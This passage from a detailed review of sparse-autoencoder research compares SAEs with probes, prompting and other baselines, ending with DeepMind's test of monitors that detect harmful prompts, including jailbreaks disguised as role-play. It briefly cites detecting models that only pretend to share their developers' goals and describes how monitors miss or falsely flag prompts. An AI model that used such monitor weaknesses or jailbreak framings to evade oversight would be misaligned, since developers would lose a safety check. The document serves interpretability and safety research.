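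The search for known-name and unknown-name latents used 68 residual-stream SAEs, one for each layer of two models. Even at the suite's smallest width, these SAEs contain 1.1 million latents. Training them would probably have taken far more compute than the rest of the study. The study may not have needed SAEs, though. Ferrando and colleagues chose the distinction between known and unknown names in advance and labelled their data by it, so they could also have trained a probe. They compared their latents with random latents and random directions, but these comparisons don't show whether a probe's direction would have steered the model just as well.

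Anthropic's researchers later revised the account of the mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that a signal for known names turns this default off.

### Latents that stay off when they should fire

A latent used to monitor a model for deception is useful only if it fires reliably when deception is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably latents fire for an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. Most of the group worked in the LASR Labs research programme; David Chanin was also at University College London, and Joseph Bloom was at Decode Research.

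They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and then a new word whose first letter it had to name. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. For each probe, they found the latent in each SAE whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction, which gave 26 "first-letter" latents per SAE. No SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes. In very sparse SAEs, the latents seldom fired on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did. Latents in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but fired on the wrong ones more often.

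The missed words followed a pattern in which a more specific latent fired instead. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", a word the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to the various forms of "short", fires instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the probe's S direction as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of S to the activation.

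Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this by turning latent 1085 off, and the model's preference for the answer S dropped sharply. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, turning the latent off made no significant difference. The information that "short" starts with S had therefore reached the answer through the latent for the word, and someone watching only latent 6510 would have missed it. The researchers named this fault feature absorption.

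The cause lies in the sparsity penalty. Let f1 be the model's direction for "starts with S" and f2 its direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Every "short" token has the activation f1 + f2, and other S words have f1 alone. A person would want one latent for each direction, with both firing on "short". Chanin and colleagues compare this dictionary with a range of alternatives, set by a number δ between 0 and 1:

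latent 1 reads f1 − δ·f2 and writes f1

latent 2 reads f2 and writes f2 + δ·f1

On other S words, latent 1 has a strength of 1 and latent 2 is off, so the output is f1, as it should be. On "short", latent 1 has a strength of 1 − δ and latent 2 a strength of 1. The output is (1 − δ)·f1 + f2 + δ·f1, which equals f1 + f2. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the error term gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. But the average L1 penalty is proportional to

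p_short · (2 − δ) + p_other

where p_short is the share of tokens that are "short" and p_other the share that are other S words. With shares of 5 and 20 percent, the sum falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. Training therefore favors δ = 1, at which latent 1 is silent on "short".

This calculation lets latent 2's direction grow longer than 1, which most SAE developers do not allow. If its length is fixed at 1, latent 2 must fire at a strength of 1.41 on "short", and absorption still lowers the penalty, but only to 0.27. Absorption also lowers the penalty in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, where the penalty counts active latents, because full absorption reduces the count on "short" from two to one.

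Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. A weaker form appeared when the first feature occurred with the second 95 percent of the time. Many pairs of concepts have this structure; for example, every mention of Paris is a mention of a city.

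To count cases in real SAEs, the team first found all the latents that together act as the detector for a letter. There can be more than one. For example, one SAE has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, which is ordinary feature splitting and easy for a researcher to notice. Next, the team collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents activated. For each word, it estimated how much the model's answer depended on each active latent. It counted the word as a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and that latent's direction contained some of the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

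Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred SAEs the team tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Choosing a different size or sparsity could therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. The method also does not work in the last eight of the model's 26 layers, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt. Spelling is a special task, so these rates do not show how often a latent for deception would fail.

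The team could compare so many SAEs because DeepMind had released them at several levels of sparsity for every layer. The SAEs the team trained itself suggest what it could have done without Gemma Scope. They cover the first eight layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the team trained each SAE on 500 million tokens with a single graphics processor. DeepMind had used 8 to 16 times as many tokens for each Gemma Scope SAE in the study. Researchers have since found ways to reduce absorption, including the nested "Matryoshka" design that DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2.

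### Whether there is one right dictionary

Bricken and colleagues suspected in 2023 that there may be no correct number of features to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Patrick Leask and Noura Al Moubayed were at Durham University, and Bart Bussmann and Michael Pearce worked independently. Their co-authors included Bloom and Tigges of Decode Research, Lee Sharkey of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Nanda.

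To test for completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. If the smaller SAE reconstructs activations better with the added latent, that latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there, and it can instead replace the most similar latents in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller dictionary.

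They worked mainly with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it fires, reconstruction error is higher than elsewhere by 22 percent in the smallest SAE and by 13 percent in the SAE that has the latent. This comparison alone would prove little, because GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and an SAE with no more latents than that is bound to leave things out. But each increase in size up to 12,288 latents also added new latents that improved the reconstruction.

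The larger dictionaries also contained latents that each resembled several latents from smaller dictionaries. These looked like the combined concepts that Lieberum and colleagues had suspected in wide SAEs. To test whether latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. They trained it to reconstruct each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones.

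A latent for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these, since a latent for "Einstein" that has absorbed the first letter contains the direction for E. Chanin and colleagues, who knew of an earlier version of this work, hoped that meta-SAEs might help repair absorption.

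GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then received descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick the latent out of five candidates. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The evidence that latents are often composite is good, but the parts account for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions. The rest may be noise, or it may include whatever is specific to Einstein and cannot be assembled from general concepts.

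This study relied on Gemma Scope less than the others did. Bussmann, Leask and others had published a first version of the stitching work in July 2024, the month of Gemma Scope's release, and GPT-2 Small was small enough for them to train eight SAEs themselves, on 300 million tokens each. They used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16K and 32K latents, to try stitching on a more modern model. Training that pair to DeepMind's standard would have taken 12 billion tokens, five times as many as the eight GPT-2 SAEs took together. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

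Their tests concerned completeness and atomicity more than uniqueness. Paulo and Belrose later cast doubt on uniqueness too, finding in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, share only some of their latents.

### The faults researchers had listed by January 2025

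*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the whole field, including the known problems with SAEs. Apollo Research compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, from the views of nearly thirty researchers, including some at Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities. Some of them had helped build the tools being criticized, Nanda and Arthur Conmy on Gemma Scope and Bloom on SAELens and Neuronpedia.

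The review treats SAEs and transcoders together as "sparse dictionary learning". Two of its criticisms are practical: reconstruction errors are too high, as in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, and the method is expensive on large models. More compute can reduce the errors. A public release spares other groups the expense, but only for the models it covers.

Other criticisms concern the idea behind SAEs. SAEs rest on the assumption that a model represents features as directions that add up, although the model's computation is nonlinear. They also don't explain how those directions are arranged. Leask and colleagues mention an example from earlier work, in which SAE latents for the days of the week form a circle. A dictionary lists these latents separately, without showing that the circle matters. Mechanistic interpretability also aims to explain a model's computation, but SAEs break down activations,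 which are the results of that computation. Finally, sparsity may be a poor stand-in for interpretability. Absorption is a clear case, because the sparser dictionary in the "short" example is the more misleading one.

Sharkey and colleagues also object that current ways of breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Without an agreed definition of a feature, researchers can compare two SAEs on error and sparsity but cannot say which one is closer to the truth. The review does not recommend going back to probes, warning that a probe needs carefully chosen data and may detect something that merely correlates with the concept and plays no part in the model's computation.

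## Outside tests against simpler methods, late 2024 to February 2025

Researchers had no list of a model's real features to check a dictionary against, so some tested SAEs indirectly, on tasks that other methods could also do. Raters may agree that a latent stands for legal citations, and steering with it may change what the model writes, but neither result shows whether a researcher should use the latent or a simpler method. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, had compared their unknown-name latent only with random latents and directions, which almost any method that uses information about the task will beat. A strong baseline is the method a competent person would use if SAEs did not exist, given the same data and as much tuning.

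In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found few earlier comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods. They listed three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task: removing a gender cue from a classifier, stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code, and finding unwanted features in a model of human preferences. They knew of only two negative results, one on separating geographic facts in GPT-2 Small and one on removing knowledge about bioweapons.

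### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

The work on gender came from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, who were based mainly at Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced test data it got the profession right only 61.9 percent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time.

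Their remedy, SHIFT, needs no balanced training data. The researchers estimate how much each latent affects the probe, inspect the most influential ones, and set to zero those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. After they removed 55 latents, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent and accuracy on gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Retraining the probe on the same biased data with those latents still set to zero raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 percent, about the same as for a probe trained on balanced data (93.0 percent). Marks and colleagues first did this with SAEs they had trained themselves, and later repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope.

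The dataset was easier than it looked. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a researcher posting as Tim deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on what remained of the biased data. The probe reached 93.7 percent accuracy. In the worst of the four groups (male and female professors, male and female nurses), it reached 89.2 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for SHIFT with retraining. These figures are for layer 1. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5 percent.

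Tim also measured how much different latents contributed. Ten of the 55 belong to an SAE placed right after the model looks up each token, before it has combined any token with its context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6 percent overall and 72.3 percent in the worst group, compared with 84 percent and 58.5 percent when only the other 45 were removed. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from latents that could do little more than recognize individual words.

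A commenter who accepted this criticism said SHIFT had been shown to work as intended, since removing the latents did stop the classifier from relying on gender, but had not been shown to outperform other techniques. The commenter also worried that SHIFT might work only where deleting words works. Still, the commenter pointed out that SHIFT can expose a misleading cue nobody has noticed, whereas a person has to know about a cue to delete the words that carry it.

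### Suppressing knowledge about bioweapons

Unlearning means making a model lose one body of knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual methods train the model's weights further (finetuning), which makes it hard to see what has changed. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy instead tried suppressing latents that a person can inspect. Farrell and Lau did the project in MATS with Conmy, of the Gemma Scope team.

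Their benchmark was the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biosecurity. Guessing gets a quarter of these right, so they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. For the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, this left 172 questions. The model got 39 of these right in every order without seeing the question, so not all of them tested knowledge.

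Farrell and colleagues began with a single latent in an SAE they had trained for that model. The latent fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question about why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people, it fires on the correct answer, which mentions selective pressure. Setting the latent to zero did not remove the knowledge, since the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99 percent. The model switched to a wrong answer, with the same confidence, only when the researchers set the latent to about −20. The latent's highest value on the benchmark's text was about 11, so −20 is almost twice as far from zero, in the opposite direction.

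For the main comparison, they used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16K latents at layer 3. They discarded latents that fired on more than 1 percent of tokens in Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on texts related to bioweapons. Whenever one of the top 10, 20 or 50 fired, they set its activation to a fixed negative value.

The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes weights in three layers to distort the model's activations on hazardous text while leaving those on Wikipedia text alone. Farrell and colleagues measured side effects by the model's accuracy on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging, and by the increase in its prediction error on 50,000 tokens of web text.

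Suppressing latents and RMU could both lower the score on hazardous questions to similar levels. Suppressing latents harmed answers to unrelated questions more, although it seemed to increase the error on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either how SAEs are trained or how researchers intervene on them would have to change a great deal before this kind of unlearning could succeed. Suppressing latents also leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it could only protect a model that people use through a company's servers.

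Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered or whether any large push would have confused the model. In Gemma 2 2B, using the directions of randomly chosen latents made the method much less effective. In the older model it made no difference, which suggests that the SAE served mainly to detect biology in that model, and that almost any disturbance would have worked once it had. RMU is also imprecise. The older model chose option A on 62 percent of questions after RMU, compared with 25 percent before. Farrell and colleagues left a comparison with ordinary steering vectors for later work. Others have kept trying to use SAEs for unlearning, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

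### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench*, a benchmark published in January 2025, included the comparison with steering vectors and covered far more concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford University and none at DeepMind, compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning and several ways of finding a direction from examples. They took their concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have helped the SAEs. But most of the competing methods could learn from texts that a language model had written with and without the concept.

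In the detection test, a method had to tell whether a text contained the concept. In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing the concept into its answer. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it dealt with the request, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

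score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. An answer scores 0 if it repeats the concept fluently but ignores the request, or if it is otherwise good but never mentions the concept.

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, a method introduced along with the benchmark, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The finetuning methods included LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. The scores below are averages over the two models and their layers.

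| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC; guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Finetuning, LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Finetuning, LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as steering with its latent. Difference-in-means, which requires only two averages and a subtraction, also beat the SAEs on both tests. When the researchers used labelled texts to choose the latent (the second SAE row), it detected concepts almost as well as a probe, so the SAEs probably failed at detection partly because many published descriptions did not fit what the latents respond to. Choosing latents this way did not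 improve steering. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered even worse than SAEs, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not necessarily good for steering.

Wu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because ReFT-r1 was their own method, but that does not affect prompting's lead. The result also depends on how researchers choose latents for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought SAEs close to LoRA on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to select and label latents.

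### A case in which prompting had failed

The most practical success that SAEs had at the time grew out of Benchify's trouble with prompting. The company used language models to write software tests and wanted tests without regular expressions (patterns for matching text), because tests that used them raised more false alarms. The prompt already contained many instructions, and whenever Benchify strengthened the one about regular expressions, the model followed others less reliably.

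In *Sieve*, a case study by the research company Tilde, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained their own SAEs for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens, mainly Python code and related instructions. The training took about nine hours on an A100 GPU. They then steered the model away from using regular expressions, but only when a relevant latent fired. This worked better than prompting and better than steering with directions from probes trained on their own labelled examples.

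Readers soon proposed a simpler method that the study had left out. A program can easily recognize a regular expression, so it could discard any test that contains one and ask the model for another. If one test in ten breaks the rule, this takes 1.11 attempts on average. One author replied that they had not considered this baseline and that it would probably perform well here. The method needs more attempts when there are many rules. With 20 independent rules, each broken a tenth of the time, only 12 percent of tests pass and the program needs 8.2 attempts on average. If steering reduced each failure rate to 1 percent, it would need 1.2. Steering may also be the better choice where no program can recognize a failure. The discussion included no measurements of the simpler method, and Benchify had not put the SAE system into use.

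### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because they wanted a test that covered more than a single case and gave SAEs a reasonable chance of winning. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation, and many different settings of those weights fit a small set of examples equally well. A k-sparse SAE probe uses at most k latents, so it has far less room to overfit, provided that some of the latents match the concept. SAE probes should therefore do best where data are poor.

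Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT led the project, which was also done in MATS. Their co-authors were Max Tegmark of MIT and, from DeepMind's Gemma Scope team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, with Nanda as senior author. The team mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with *Llama Scope*.

They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset they took the model's activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations,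 from plain logistic regression to small neural networks. They scored each probe by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that it gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example.

Each dataset offers many chances for some SAE probe to come out ahead by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each scores 0.78 or 0.82 on the test data with equal probability. One method alone averages 0.80, but the better of the two averages 0.81, because at least one of them gets 0.82 three times out of four. Adding a method that is no better than the first would thus appear to raise the result. To avoid this, the team let a hypothetical user pick the method with the best AUC on separate validation data, then recorded that method's AUC on the test data. They did this once with only the standard methods in the pool and once with SAE probes added:

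gain = test AUC of the method picked from the larger pool − test AUC of the method picked from the smaller pool

Kantamneni and colleagues named this design the "quiver of arrows", with SAE probes as the new arrow. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result became slightly worse. They had expected this because an SAE's reconstruction loses some information. They then made the conditions harder in four ways.

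They tested scarce data by varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and class imbalance by varying the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 percent. In both tests the gain from SAE probes was about zero at every setting, even though the procedure picked them for up to 40 datasets. To test label noise, they gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. To test the fourth condition, distribution shift, they made the test data differ in kind from the training data on eight datasets by translating the texts, altering the spelling or syntax of names, or otherwise changing the material. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these datasets.

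One of the shifted datasets, which tests whether a text contains the phrase "living room", shows why. A single latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on French translations. When the team had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so it was closer to a latent for the English words than for the concept of a living room.

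The team compared eight SAE designs, from the ReLU SAEs of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024, and found at most a slight, statistically insignificant trend toward better probes with newer designs. JumpReLU and competing designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but this did not noticeably improve probes. Probes built on sparser SAEs performed worse.

### Early results that disappeared

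In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that one apparent advantage after another disappeared when they improved the baseline. SAE probes at first seemed to do better on some of the noisiest datasets, but the researchers had been taking the best score on the test data, a mistake that the quiver design prevents. When they chose methods using validation data instead, they could no longer tell in advance which one would do better.

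Sparse autoencoders also helped find a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. This led the team to discover that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about style. Nanda suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over unrelated text to see where it responded most. This was also on punctuation, so the baseline would have revealed the same flaw.

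Results were similar on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text repeatedly disagreed with the labels, and often the labels were wrong. In a sample of 1,000, a quarter of the labels were wrong according to the majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression also exposed such errors, but on the mislabelled sentences the latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the logistic regression probe did, perhaps because a single latent has little capacity to fit the mistakes in its training data.

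The last case was a report by Anthropic researchers in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about bioweapons. To use information from the whole text, they took each latent's highest value on any token, and they did the same with each dimension of the raw activations. This made the baseline weak, because a high value for a latent means that its concept appears somewhere in the text, while a high value for a raw dimension need not mean anything in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this pooling on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes had won on 2.2 percent of datasets when every method used only the last token, and pooling raised this to 19.6 percent. The team then built a better baseline, a probe that learns one direction to weight each token and another to score it. Adding this probe to the baseline methods lowered the figure to 8.7 percent.

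According to the post, finding the faults in the datasets was still considerably easier with SAE latents, because Neuronpedia already had texts and descriptions for them. Kantamneni and Engels also suspected that their baseline would miss a misleading cue if it was only the second or third most important thing a probe relied on, whereas an SAE probe lists its latents separately.

### Whether probing is a fair test of SAEs

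A reader of the post objected that even a perfect SAE, with one latent for every feature and no reconstruction error, might do worse than a dense probe in this comparison. The model may not represent a concept such as "this sentence follows from that one" as a direction, or the concept may consist of too many simpler features for a probe restricted to 16 or 128 latents. In either case, a dense probe can still do fairly well by combining many weak signals. Using layer 20 for every dataset makes this worse, since the model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. More generally, the reader argued that SAEs are mainly for finding things nobody has thought to look for, and that testing them on concepts chosen in advance provides little evidence of how well they do this.

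Kantamneni and colleagues had made a similar concession in the paper, writing that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. A reply under the post, apparently by one of them, conceded that the fixed layer somewhat favors dense probes, but the writer would be surprised if this made a big difference. The writer also agreed that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features, but said the hope had been that SAEs would be useful more broadly. If SAEs capture the model's own concepts, and those aren't the concepts people care about, then SAEs are much less useful for practical work. The writer wanted to see a practical task that becomes possible only when SAEs have revealed how a model computes something.

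The objection is therefore strongest for discovery and circuit tracing, which none of these tests attempted, and weaker for monitoring. DeepMind's own team was about to report a monitoring experiment on harmful requests.

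## DeepMind's own test and its decision, March 2025

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, eight members of DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs had done worse than ordinary linear probes at recognizing harmful requests, and announced in the same post that the team would stop giving priority to fundamental research on SAEs. The eight included Lieberum, Conmy and Nanda, who had all worked on Gemma Scope and had earlier asked outside researchers for comparisons with fair baselines.

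### Choosing the task

The team had put a lot of work into SAEs without a good way to measure how well SAEs worked. SAEs found far more structure than chance would produce, but typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia would show latents firing for no clear reason. Smith and colleagues no longer believed that SAEs in their current form capture one true set of concepts, and were not sure such a set exists.

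An imperfect tool could still be useful, for example for finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, but it was hard to tell whether work on SAEs brought anyone closer to that. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with such ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task on which SAEs might have an advantage, which they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and which had a measurable result that other people care about. Even a score close to the baseline's would have been a good sign, as long as the SAE reached it in a clearly different way.

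The DeepMind team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The unfamiliar prompts matter because developers want a monitor to catch jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

The team expected a dense probe to do better on familiar data, since it learns from labelled examples and an SAE does not. It expected a sparse SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data. The team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have a latent or a small group of latents for each. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on those concepts. A dense probe could also use accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a small difference in average length, which would cause errors on new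 data.

### How the experiment worked

Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful if the user wanted the model to do something harmful or help with it. The label did not depend on the model's answer, so a harmful prompt kept its label even when a jailbreak succeeded.

For training and validation, the DeepMind researchers took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set came from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests; an internal DeepMind chat dataset; and a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound toxic, which chat models often refuse by mistake.

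The team also disguised harmful prompts with jailbreaks, most of which present the request as part of a role-play. It made harmless prompts look dangerous by keeping an alarming text but asking the model to do something innocuous with it, such as count its words. A detector that simply reacts to alarming words would wrongly flag these harmless prompts.

The training data included four of the jailbreaks and two of the innocuous tasks. The OOD set used two others of each. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data to make the test harder. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

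The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that had given the most reliable results. A probe needs a single list of numbers, but each token in a prompt has its own, so the team tried two ways of producing one list. One took each number's highest value across the prompt, and the other used only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Taking the highest values generally worked slightly better. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harm at the end-of-turn token. This might explain why Anthropic's researchers, working on bioweapons prompts, had gained much more from taking the highest values.

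The team compared a dense linear probe with SAE probes that used 1 to 50 latents. It chose the latents either by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless prompts or by fitting a probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. The two selection methods gave similar results.

It also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This has little practical use, but it separates two possible causes of failure. If w is the probe's list of weights, d_i the direction of latent i and f_i its strength, the probe's score on a reconstruction is

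w · x̂ = f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + ... + a constant

The sum covers the whole dictionary, so this probe can use every latent. If it does worse than a probe on the original activations, the SAE must have lost information useful for the task, because the number of latents was not limited.

After disappointing early results, the team worried that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs might lack latents specific to chat, because their training data had contained no answers written by the chat model. The team therefore trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones on such data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount. Other variations, such as resetting some latents before finetuning or adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data, made no clear difference. Smith and colleagues used the finetuned SAEs for their main results. They recommend that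 others who need chat SAEs take an SAE trained on ordinary text and finetune it on a little chat data.

### Results

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. This means that on unfamiliar prompts, it scored the harmless prompt higher in about one in a thousand pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. The result surprised Smith and colleagues, who had thought the task was complex. They expect that developers could already use linear probes, which take little compute, to monitor their most advanced models for unsafe behaviour.

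A monitor with an AUROC of 0.999 can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two averages catches 98.6 percent of harmful prompts and flags 1.4 percent of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the monitor raises about 15 false alarms for every harmful prompt it catches. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful prompts.

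A probe using a single latent was much worse and could not even fit the training data. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data brought the best single latent close to the dense probe in some cases on the out-of-distribution set. Overall, it closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes.

With more latents, the SAE probes did fit the training data. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that this takes about 20, but in their detailed results they say that 5 or more largely close the gap to the dense probe. They also describe the OOD results inconsistently, calling the SAE probes "distinctly worse" in the summary but saying elsewhere that a small gap generally remains. In both accounts, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost accuracy on unfamiliar data while the dense probe did not.

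The probes trained on reconstructions did worse too. The table shows how much AUROC they lost compared with probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss hardly mattered on familiar prompts, perhaps because many cues point to the same answer. On unfamiliar prompts, the AUROC fell by 0.048, from about 0.999 to 0.951, which raised the number of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in a thousand to about 49 in a thousand. These probes could use every latent, so the SAEs had discarded information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

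The experiment covers one concept in one model. Smith and colleagues find it odd that so many ways of finetuning the SAEs gave such similar results, and they suspect their setup was too noisy to show real differences between the methods. They cite Apollo Research's work on detecting deceptive behaviour, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes, but they do not claim that this would hold for every kind of unfamiliar data.

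### Flaws the SAEs revealed in the data

SAEs were more useful before the final comparison, when they helped Smith and colleagues find flaws in the dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that the harmless set included questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They also found and removed formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

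This made the final comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. Without the cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned some of these accidental cues and done worse on new data, so some of its success may be due to SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by checking which texts an ordinary probe responds to most, and Smith and colleagues thought the same check would probably have worked for them too.

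The flaws are in the data, so the SAE used to find them does not have to belong to the model that a developer wants to monitor. A developer could examine a dataset with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, correct it, and then use it to train a probe on a larger model that has no SAEs. This would avoid the high cost of training SAEs for that model.

### Why the sparse probes transferred badly

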